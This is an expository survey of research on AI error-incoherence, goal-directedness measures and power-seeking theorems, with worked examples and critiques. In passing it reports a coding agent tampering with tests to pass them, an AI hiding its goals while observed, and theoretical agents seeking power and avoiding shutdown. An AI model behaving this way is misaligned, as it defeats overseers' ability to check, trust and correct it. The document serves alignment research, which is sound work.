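Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and measure its error by the sum of the squared differences from (1, 0, 0, 0). Every wrong answer then has an error of 2. In ten runs, a small model answers A twice and B eight times, while a large model answers A eight times and B twice.

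| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Squared bias | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The large model makes a quarter as many mistakes as the small model, but its answers vary exactly as much. Its error-incoherence is therefore four times as high.

For a single question of this kind, let *p* be the share of correct answers and *C* the probability that two wrong answers, drawn at random, are the same. The average error is 2(1 − *p*) and the squared bias is (1 − *p*)²(1 + *C*), so

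error-incoherence = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 + *C*)/2

The score therefore rises when the wrong answers become more varied, as the word "incoherence" suggests, but it also rises when the model becomes more accurate.

Hägele and colleagues mainly report a version based on logarithms, and found similar patterns with the squared version. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that the logarithmic version gives more extreme scores when each answer is a single letter. Its score is close to 1 whenever the most common answer is correct, even if the model rarely gives any other. A model that answered correctly in eight runs out of nine scored 1.000, slightly more than the 0.940 scored by a model that split its answers evenly among three options. A model that gave the same wrong answer in eight runs and the correct answer in the ninth scored 0.125.

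### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The tasks included MMLU, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, 500 programming problems from SWE-Bench Verified, and safety questions on subjects such as being disconnected. The models attempted each question or problem at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three samples with each set, so part of the variation may come from changes to the prompt.

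On every task, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. On the science and programming tasks total error rose too, so variance grew in absolute terms, not just as a share of error. Lower accuracy can't explain this result, since on its own it would reduce the incoherence score. RobertM, who rejects most of the study's conclusions, accepts this one.

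Models reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty may be the real cause. One commenter on RobertM's post argued that the result is trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes, while there is no reason to expect them to produce more consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But bias in these tests includes every consistent mistake, such as a common misconception, and harder questions could also produce more of those.

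To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts. Differences between questions can't explain this result, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning causes error-incoherence. Short arguments may be able to make only one answer to a question plausible, while long arguments can make several plausible. Confusion in some attempts may also make a model both reason for longer and answer less predictably.

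In contrast, a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing anything else. Across 1,171 problems, with eight attempts at each, reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. For the 32-billion-parameter model on hard science questions, the probability that two wrong answers matched rose from 0.61 to 0.74. The pattern held in all nine combinations with enough problems on which both modes made repeated errors.

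These findings are compatible, because error-incoherence can rise even as the remaining mistakes become more systematic. If reasoning raises accuracy on a question from 60 to 80 per cent, and the probability that two wrong answers match from 0.6 to 0.75, the formula gives an error-incoherence of 0.68 before and 0.825 after. Althoubi also distinguishes having a model reason at all from making it reason for longer, and cites 2025 work by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing models to continue past their natural stopping point made their answers more varied.

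If longer tasks do cause more scattered failures, it is still unclear how. Hägele and colleagues suggest that small deviations accumulate over a long sequence unless something corrects them. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* (2026), a LessWrong post, proposes that models lose track of information they read much earlier, and suggests repeating that information just before the decision to see whether the mistake disappears.

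### Larger models

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but higher error-incoherence on the hardest group. In Google's Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence rose slightly with size on the hardest questions and fell on the other four groups. In Meta's Llama 3 family, it did not rise. RobertM objected that the paper's abstract emphasised the exceptions. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings showed a clear positive relation. But one of those two is his own 2023 survey, which measures opinions about coherence rather than variation between runs.

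Graham and colleagues re-analysed the study's data for all three model families using four other measures: the entropy (spread) of the answers, how often two attempts disagreed, how often an attempt differed from the model's most common answer, and how often the model missed a question it usually got right. On GPQA and the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family.

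The share of error due to variance can easily rise while the rate of disagreement between runs falls. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions out of ten, and slips on the other five in 20 per cent of runs. A large model always gives the same wrong answer to one question, slips on five in 10 per cent of runs, and always gets the remaining four right. The large model departs from its usual answer half as often, but slips make up a third of its mistakes, compared with a sixth of the small model's, because there are far fewer questions it always gets wrong. The logarithmic version of error-incoherence is roughly the proportion of mistakes that are slips.

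The re-analysis supports the claim that scaling up a language model can remove its consistent mistakes faster than its occasional ones. It leaves little support for the broader claim that larger models are less consistent.

### Training a model to optimise

Hägele and colleagues also tested whether a model learns what to aim for before it learns to aim reliably. They generated paths with a simple procedure that moves downhill in small steps on a bowl-shaped function of four variables. They then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict each step. After training, each model started from 4,096 different points and took 2,048 steps from each, using only its own predictions.

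Larger models ended closer to the bottom of the bowl, and their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the models learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to follow it over a long sequence. The models always chose their most likely prediction, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeating the same run.

RobertM objects that the small models' bias reflects a lack of ability. They lost the path and stalled, which also kept their variance low, but they weren't pursuing a different goal. This is a serious problem for treating bias as a stand-in for misaligned goals. Another commenter defends the experiment as some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good general optimisers, but leaves open how strong that evidence is. The models had only one objective to learn, and every training example demonstrated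 it, so the experiment provides little evidence about a system that could satisfy its training by adopting any of several goals.

### Averaging several attempts

Averaging attempts reduces variance without affecting bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question, each giving probabilities for the options, and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance of the group averages fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts. For example, if a single attempt has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging three attempts cuts the variance to 0.1 and the error-incoherence to 0.5. With 32 attempts, the error-incoherence is below 0.09, and nearly all the remaining error comes from bias.

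The systematic part of a model's error can be large. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) looked at questions on which the most common of a model's 20 answers was wrong. The wrong answers often converged on a single option, so taking more samples from the same model would only have made the mistake look better supported. This concentration was greater in larger models and in those designed for reasoning.

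An agent usually can't average its actions in this way, for example by sending an email 32 times, but Hägele and colleagues expect other methods of error correction to have a similar effect. High variance in a single run may therefore be a poor guide to a system that checks its plans before acting.

### What the score implies about danger

Hägele and colleagues read their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals that nobody trained the AI to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down.

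RobertM mainly objects that error-incoherence ignores the total amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 scores almost 1, yet hardly ever fails, and RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't pursue goals against people's interests. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything has no variance, so it counts as perfectly coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepts the point about the broken model but considers the first model much less worrying than one whose errors come mostly from bias. He argues that if the first model did pursue an unintended goal, the goal would differ between copies and over time.

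The measurements compare the outcomes of separate runs, so they support the part of his reply about copies better than the part about time. Longer runs differ more from one another, but that doesn't show that an agent's goal changes during a run.

Variation can also be a sign of skill. The best strategy in rock, paper, scissors is to choose each move at random with equal probability, and a commenter pointed out that a perfect player would therefore look incoherent. In many other games and conflicts, opponents can exploit predictable behaviour.

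The two sides also disagree about an AI that hides its goals until it can act on them. Sohl-Dickstein classifies its failures as bias, since it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM had already argued, in reply to another commenter, that such a system could look friendly and "incoherent" while anyone was measuring it. Both may be right, because Sohl-Dickstein is classifying what the system would eventually do, which can't be seen in tests that only record its behavior under observation.

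After these exchanges, the researchers narrowed their wording. Another co-author wrote that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and listed two kinds of coherence that the study had not examined: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with each other. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence", and a revised blog post describes the measure as inconsistently related to model intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppiness in the first version of the post but stood by the paper. He expects measured trends to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

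Hägele and colleagues emphasise that their study is limited to tasks with clear targets, such as a correct option or a set of software tests, and they believe these targets matched what people wanted. Where targets don't match what people want, part of the bias comes from the training objective itself. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with them. As models improve, variance and failures to meet the training objective should both shrink, but the gap between that objective and what people intended will remain. The researchers therefore recommend relatively more work on badly specified objectives.

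### Newer models

In a later study, Graham and colleagues wanted to rule out ambiguous questions and indifference between answers as reasons for a model changing its answer. They wrote 175 questions with a clear meaning and either high stakes or an obviously better answer, such as whether it is safe to drive home after four beers. They put each question 20 times to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and had another model sort the replies into incompatible positions.

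The models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 equally common positions per question. All 20 replies were compatible on 71 to 94 per cent of questions, depending on the model. A version of GPT-4.1 that the experimenters had trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions and described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. Narrow training like this, which researchers often use to create misaligned models for study, may therefore produce models with no stable goal.

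These results don't contradict the finding about long reasoning. Graham and colleagues chose questions on which a sensible model's answers have little reason to vary, and they switched reasoning off or kept it low in the models that had it. They state that a low score doesn't prove a model is coherent.

Agents on longer tasks are much less reliable. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78 per cent of tasks, but in all ten on only about 36 per cent, so its results varied between runs on roughly 42 per cent of tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found low consistency of outcomes in every model tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order. The difference in order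 may mean only that an agent can reach the same goal in several ways.

### Consistency within a run

An agent can have low error-incoherence, or satisfy the axioms of rational choice, while pursuing a terrible goal. But the axioms concern how an agent's different choices fit together, whereas error-incoherence concerns repetitions of the same task and requires a correct answer to compare them with.

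An agent can therefore satisfy one standard and fail the other. The agent that pays to swap A for C, C for B and B for A may make the same three losing trades in every run. Its preferences are cyclic, but its error-incoherence is then 0 because its choices don't vary between runs. Similarly, GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were systematically inconsistent, though repeating a question rarely changed the answer.

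Suppose a shopping agent is told to buy apples, but in half its runs it misreads the instructions at the start and decides to buy pears. In every run, it then buys as much of the chosen fruit as it can afford. Its purchases within each run satisfy the axioms, although its error-incoherence is 0.5. A larger budget would help it in every run, whichever fruit it chose.

One commenter on RobertM's post doubted that a capable agent would stay in this condition for long. If chance features of a situation determine its goal today, and it loses some of that information overnight, it may adopt a different goal tomorrow and undo its own work. Whether this happens would depend on what the agent remembers. To test it, researchers would have to follow an agent's goal through a single long run. Hägele and colleagues did not measure this kind of consistency within a transcript.

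## Measuring how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour

The tests of beliefs and preferences detect contradictions, and measuring error-incoherence requires a correct answer for comparison. None of these methods measures whether an agent's actions look like the pursuit of a goal, although the argument that AI will seek power depends on this. Researchers call this property goal-directedness but have no agreed definition of it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a paper addressed to mathematicians, still calls for definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough for measuring an AI system.

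Any behaviour maximises some utility function, so a useful score has to exclude goals that an observer could invent afterwards to fit the behaviour. One approach draws goals at random, another limits what the goals can be about, and a third states the goal in advance.

### Policies that random goals would produce

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, a project mentored by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, compare two ways of generating a policy. One is to draw a reward function at random, giving a number between −1 and 1 to each state of a small world or to each move between states, and then find the policy that collects the most reward over time. The other is to pick an action for each state at random. The score is a ratio:

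*G*(π) = P(π | optimising a random reward) / P(π | choosing actions at random)

Suppose a robot lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step can stay or move to the other room. It has four possible policies, so a random choice picks each with probability 1/4. If rewards are assigned to the rooms at random, the best policy is to go to the better room and stay there. Each room is the better one half the time, so the two policies of this kind each score (1/2) / (1/4) = 2. The other two policies are optimal only if the rewards tie exactly, so they score 0.

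The scores change if each of the four possible moves, including "stay in A" and "stay in B", has its own reward. A robot that cares about the distant future as much as the present compares the reward for staying in A, the reward for staying in B, and the average of the two rewards for switching. Switching is the best of the three with probability 7/24.

| Policy | Score with rewards for rooms | Score with rewards for moves |
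|---|---|---|
| Go to A and stay | 2 | 1.42 |
| Go to B and stay | 2 | 1.42 |
| Always switch rooms | 0 | 1.17 |
| Never leave the starting room | 0 | 0 |

The robot that always switches rooms behaves the same way in both columns, but only the second column includes goals that would explain its behaviour. If only the robot's next reward counted, all four policies would score 1 in the second column. Xu and Rivera argue more loosely that short-sighted policies tend to score low.

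In larger worlds there are too many reward functions to check. Xu and Rivera therefore mix equal numbers of policies from the two sources and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from the optimiser, the policy's score is *p*/(1 − *p*). They also use a version with "sparse" reward functions, in which only some moves carry a reward, because these are simpler.

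Xu and Rivera tested the method on 10,000 random worlds with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. The most informative feature was how often a policy stayed put. The optimiser's policies did so less often and passed through states with more exits. Xu and Rivera connect this with power-seeking, since keeping options open helps with many goals. The result shows that optimisation can make policies measurably different, but they chose these features because earlier theory had predicted them. The difference also depends on the world. When actions led to random places, no optimal policy came up more than about three times across 10,000 random reward functions, so the optimiser's policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones.

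In a harder test, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers on policies for a simulated taxi, then took other taxi policies and changed 70 to 80 actions in each so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The scores should have fallen but barely changed, which suggests that the classifiers had learned to detect something other than goal-directedness. In an experiment with Llama 2, a classifier could tell whether training had used one, ten or all of the tokens in each passage. This result is about the training signal and does not show that the model has a goal.

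### How well a goal predicts actions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a candidate utility function. For each level of success an agent could have, they find the most random policy that achieves it, which gives a range of imaginary agents from careless to perfect. MEG is the predictive advantage of the best-fitting one over a uniform guess. For a single choice among *n* actions,

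MEG = max over β of the average of [ln P_β(action) − ln(1/*n*)]

where P_β(action) is proportional to e^(β × expected utility of the action), and β measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. With several decisions, the terms add up.

In their example, a mouse is equally likely to see cheese on its left or its right, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting agent does the same, so the average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

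When the agent's goal is unknown, MEG is the highest score of any candidate goal. For example, a mouse that always turns left scores 0 if the candidate goals concern only whether it gets the cheese, because it finds the cheese half the time, as a random mouse would. It scores 0.69 if the candidates can also concern where it ends up.

If any goal can be a candidate, some goal will fit any given deterministic policy perfectly. Every such policy then gets the maximum score, and MEG measures only how far the agent's actions are from random. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues consider it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs.

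"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in a grid of 40 squares where an agent has to reach a goal while wind blows it towards a cliff. The paper widens the goal in stages and calculates MEG for an optimal policy at each stage.

| Size of goal region | MEG for the true goal | MEG for the best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
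| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the goal is wide, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicts its moves better than the true one. In the first row, the true goal scores higher than the best goal found. This couldn't happen with a perfect search, but the search uses a neural network and guarantees only a lower bound on the best possible score.

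The score for the true goal was also very sensitive to noise. For a policy that acted randomly a tenth of the time, the true goal scored only 2.4, while the best-fitting goal found scored 26.1. One likely reason is that MEG's imaginary agents make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this policy was as likely to move randomly beside the cliff as anywhere else.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent's actions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, its MEG for those variables is at least as high as its MEG for the target. An agent with a goal for next week must therefore look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow, so an observer can look for evidence without waiting a week. But the intermediate variables have to include everything through which the agent affects the target, so the theorem doesn't imply that the agent will pursue any particular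 means, such as money.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

A mouse with a poor sense of smell and a mouse that isn't hungry might both find the cheese 80 per cent of the time. MEG gives them the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two cases by comparing an agent's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

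goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose the goal is to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, whose heights range from 5 to 10 centimetres. Towers built from random pairs average 15 centimetres. If a model measures blocks well enough to average 16.8 centimetres but averages 16.2, it achieves 1.2 of the possible 1.8 centimetres of improvement over random, so it scores 0.67. A model that averages 16.2 because it can't measure blocks well enough to do better scores 1.

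Everitt and colleagues estimated the abilities from separate subtasks. In the tower task, a model could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading contained random error. They first asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that made the same errors and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal height and building the towers despite random disruptions and irrelevant extracts from Wikipedia.

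They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, which suggests the score reflects something general about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

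Part of the shortfall could come from models performing worse in long conversations. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so conversation length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Developers may also have trained the models to be brief, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The test can't distinguish an agent without much of a goal from one that is pursuing a different goal.

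*[Interim research report] Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, a 2024 post by Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn, instead counts competence as part of goal-directedness, since an incompetent agent with a bad goal is less dangerous. This makes sense for judging how dangerous a particular model is, but the ability-relative score is more useful for guessing what a more capable model with similar tendencies would do.

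### The same agents under all three scores

Three hypothetical robots help compare the measures. Each gets equal numbers of red cubes, red balls, blue cubes and blue balls, and puts each object in a left or a right bin. The first has a simple goal and puts red objects on the left and blue ones on the right. The second has a more complicated goal and puts red cubes and blue balls on the left and everything else on the right. The third tosses a coin for each object. All three can recognise the objects and move them without mistakes.

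The candidate goals can depend only on colour, or they can give a separate value to each kind of object in each bin. There are 16 fixed policies. Random colour goals produce only four of them, each equally often, so the simple robot's policy scores (1/4) / (1/16) = 4. The coin-tossing robot has no fixed policy, so its score in the first two rows is the average score of a randomly chosen policy, which is always 1.

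| Measure | Simple goal | Complicated goal | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards, colour goals only | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Random rewards, any goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MEG per object, colour goals only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| MEG per object, any goal | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Use of abilities, when told to sort by colour | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Use of abilities, when told to follow the complicated rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |

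When any goal is allowed, MEG gives both rule-following robots the maximum, because it is enough for one goal to predict the actions well. The random-reward score is the same for both robots as for a random policy, because it depends on how many goals would lead to the same policy, and here every policy has an equal share of the goals. When only colour goals count, the robot with the complicated goal scores lower than an average random policy, even though it achieves its goal perfectly.

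A compromise is to allow every goal but favour simple ones. If we draw half the goals at random from the colour goals and half from all possible goals, the simple robot scores 2.5 and the complicated one 0.5. Other weights would give other scores, and the robots' behaviour doesn't help us choose the weights.

The measures also disagree about imperfect agents. Suppose two robots each sort 70 per cent of objects correctly by colour, one because it sees colours poorly and the other because it is careless. Both have a MEG of 0.08. On the measure of how well an agent uses its abilities, the first robot scores 1 if it is doing as well as its eyesight allows, and the careless robot scores 0.4.

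A low MEG is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, because the robot with the complicated goal would lose as much by being switched off as the one with the simple goal. A high MEG is equally weak evidence of danger if the candidate goals include ones about the agent's own actions, because an agent that follows a fixed list of instructions would get the same score.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are good guesses at an animal's goals in most situations, but researchers are much less sure what drives language models have, if any. They are also often unsure what a model believes, and the same action can serve different goals under different beliefs.

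### Judging actions by the model's own map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, try to infer what a model believes from its internal representations. They had GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square in text mazes that it could see in full. It made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

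Some mazes contained a key. When the model needed the key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its few wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys matter in games, though an observer might conclude that it had a goal of collecting keys.

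They then trained a small neural network to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. In the resulting maps, 70 to 75 per cent of squares were correct, and the agent and the goal were usually near their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been optimal in the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from the model's imprecise representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

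The inference is plausible but not secure. Overall, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded maps, compared with about 87 per cent in the real mazes. If the decoded maps matched what the model believed, we would expect the reverse. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they reduced a blurred position to a single square, and the fit improved when they allowed several possible positions. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal. Even with one position, a wrong move will often suit a misplaced goal by chance, since two of the four directions usually lead closer to a goal in an open grid. Repeating the analysis with goals misplaced at random would show how much of the 57.9 per cent is due to chance.

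A more direct test would be to change the map and watch what the model does. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* recommends such interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores one. Arghal and colleagues could read a map from a single layer of the network, but in early attempts, editing a single layer at the same points in the text did not redirect the model. Its choice of moves changed only when they edited every layer at once.

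## Theorems about power-seeking by agents that do not optimise

Nobody can yet read an AI agent's goals from its internal workings with much confidence, so some researchers have tried to predict what agents will do by asking which choices most possible goals would favour. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many simple environments, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Here "most" means that if we reassign any reward function's rewards to the environment's states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favour the choice that leaves more options as favour the one that leaves fewer.

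An optimal agent has perfectly coherent preferences and never makes a mistake, so this theorem does not apply to any of the models in the experiments above. A later extension does not require the agent to be optimal.

### When changing the goal changes the choice

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, consider any procedure that takes a setting θ and selects an outcome. The setting might be a utility function, the reward function for a training run, or just a number. Let *p*(*X* | θ) be the probability that the outcome falls in the set *X*. The procedure is retargetable from a set A to a set B if there is a permutation φ, a fixed way of reshuffling the setting, such that

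whenever *p*(A | θ) > *p*(B | θ), *p*(B | φ(θ)) > *p*(A | φ(θ))

A single permutation turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If *n* different permutations do this and never lead to the same new setting, then among all the permuted versions of any θ, those that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least *n* to 1. This is because each setting that favours A has *n* partners that favour B, and no two settings share a partner.

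The result concerns power because some sets of outcomes are available only to an agent that stays alive or has resources, and these sets are usually larger. This implies, as Turner (2022) notes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead an agent to seek it. If *n* is 500, for example, at least 99.8 per cent of the reshuffled settings favour B or are neutral.

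The definition requires very little of the procedure. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, the procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. Five of its six settings lead to survival, although the number is not a goal in any ordinary sense. A procedure that chooses death at every setting is not retargetable.

### Three outcomes and six goals

Their main example comes from the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills the player, the player eats an apple, or the player eats a cherry. Set A contains only death, and set B contains the two fruits. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and death gets each value in two of them.

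An optimal chooser takes the outcome with the highest utility and a utility-minimising chooser takes the lowest. A satisficing chooser picks at random among outcomes that are good enough, here those with a utility of at least 3. A Boltzmann chooser favours better outcomes without always taking the best:

P(outcome) = e^(*u*/*T*) / (sum of e^(*u*/*T*) over all outcomes)

Here *u* is the outcome's utility, and the temperature *T* sets the amount of randomness. If death has utility 10 and *T* is 1, the probability of death is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + e⁵ + 1), or 0.993. The table shows the probability of survival.

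| Chooser | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Utility-minimising | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Satisficing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann, *T* = 1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann, *T* = 5 | 0.335 | 0.755 | 0.910 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann, *T* = 100 | 0.650 | 0.667 | 0.683 | 2/3 |

The average is the same in every row because none of these choosers distinguishes between outcomes except by their utilities. Each outcome has each utility equally often over the six assignments, so its average probability is 1/3. Two of the three outcomes involve survival, so the average probability of survival is 2/3. Someone who ignored the utilities and picked uniformly at random would survive equally often.

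The theorem is about how many assignments favour survival, not the average probability of survival. For the optimal chooser, and for the Boltzmann chooser at temperatures of 1 and 5, four assignments favour survival and two favour death. At a temperature of 100, all six favour survival, including the two in which death is the best outcome. The change happens at about 10.4. By this count, the tendency to survive looks strongest when the agent's goal has almost no influence on what it does.

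The differences between columns show the influence of the goal. Changing death from the worst outcome to the best lowers the chance of survival by 99 percentage points at a temperature of 1, by 58 points at 5, and by 3 points at 100. Over the same temperatures, MEG, the goal-directedness score that MacDermott and colleagues proposed, falls from 1.06 to 0.27 to less than 0.001.

The agents also respond differently when survival becomes worse than death. Suppose death is worth 0 and each fruit now reduces utility by 20, which makes death the best outcome. The optimal chooser switches from always surviving to always dying. For the agent with a temperature of 100, the chance of survival falls only from 68 to 64 per cent. This agent usually survives, but it isn't pursuing survival, because its chance of surviving hardly depends on whether survival is better than death.

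The theorem therefore also applies to agents that aren't coherent maximisers, but the more random the agent is, the less the result has to do with pursuing goals. The utility-minimising chooser is little evidence about incoherent agents, because minimising a utility function is the same as maximising its negative.

### Incoherence that blocks the result

Every chooser in the table has a fixed utility for each outcome, even if it doesn't maximise utility. Turner and Tadepalli extend the result to any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of its options. An agent with cyclic preferences has no such utilities, and it may not be retargetable.

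Suppose an agent prefers the apple to the cherry, the cherry to death, and death to the apple. It compares two outcomes, then compares the winner with the third. Whichever pair it starts with, it chooses the third outcome. Reshuffling the outcomes in its preferences either leaves the cycle unchanged or reverses it, and the third outcome wins in both cases. If the agent always considers death last, it always dies. If it considers the outcomes in random order, it survives two-thirds of the time, but only because each outcome is equally likely to come last and two of the three are not death.

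An agent can also fail to be retargetable because it can't reliably carry out its choices. The random choosers in the theorem pick a final outcome at random and then reach it, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose reaching either fruit takes 20 moves, and each move has a 5 per cent chance of a fatal slip. An agent that always aims for a fruit then survives only 36 per cent of the time. Death is more likely than survival under all six assignments, so reshuffling can't retarget the agent towards survival. This is a serious restriction on the theorem if variation between runs grows with task length, as Hägele and colleagues found.

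A training process can have the same limitation. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores rooms full of traps and collects items. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever its reward. Suppose instead that an algorithm can explore three more rooms and gets a reward for each item it holds at the end. If a key is worth more than a sword, it may stay in the first room, where there is a key. Swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods tend to be more retargetable, and speculate that sufficiently advanced ones will produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward function.

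In this version of the argument, θ is the reward function that developers use in training. The trained agent need not have that reward as its goal, or any consistent goal, as long as changing the reward would redirect its behaviour. The argument therefore suits partly coherent systems unusually well. However, applying it to real training processes requires showing that they are retargetable towards outcomes that require power, and the detailed analysis so far covers only simple decisions and a video game.

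The prediction also depends on whether the rewards are for actions or for their later consequences. The player in Montezuma's Revenge has five actions. Suppose that at the start four of them would be fatal and only climbing down the ladder is safe. If each action has a different reward, four-fifths of the ways of reshuffling the rewards favour a fatal action. If the rewards are instead for what is on the screen 1,000 steps later, most reshuffles favour climbing down, because a living player can reach many more screens.

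### Power as a range of possible lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) returns to agents that maximise expected utility, but makes fewer assumptions about their goals and environments. Tarsney doubts that the threat of sure losses will make real agents maximisers, and instead treats maximising expected utility as a definition of instrumental rationality. The agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. At any point, its remaining strategies determine which lotteries over outcomes it can bring about, and roughly, the wider that range, the more power it has.

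Since we don't know the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random under three conditions. Reshuffling utilities among outcomes leaves their probability unchanged, no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance, and the agent almost never values all outcomes equally. A ranking of positions is then a convergent instrumental goal in one of three strengths. Given a choice between two positions, an agent with random utilities is

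- at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one (weak convergence);
- more likely to choose it (strict convergence);
- certain, with probability 1, to choose it (absolute convergence).

Each must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets the three conditions. The strength of the convergence depends on how we define "a wider range".

| The first position gives more power than the second if | Strongest convergence |
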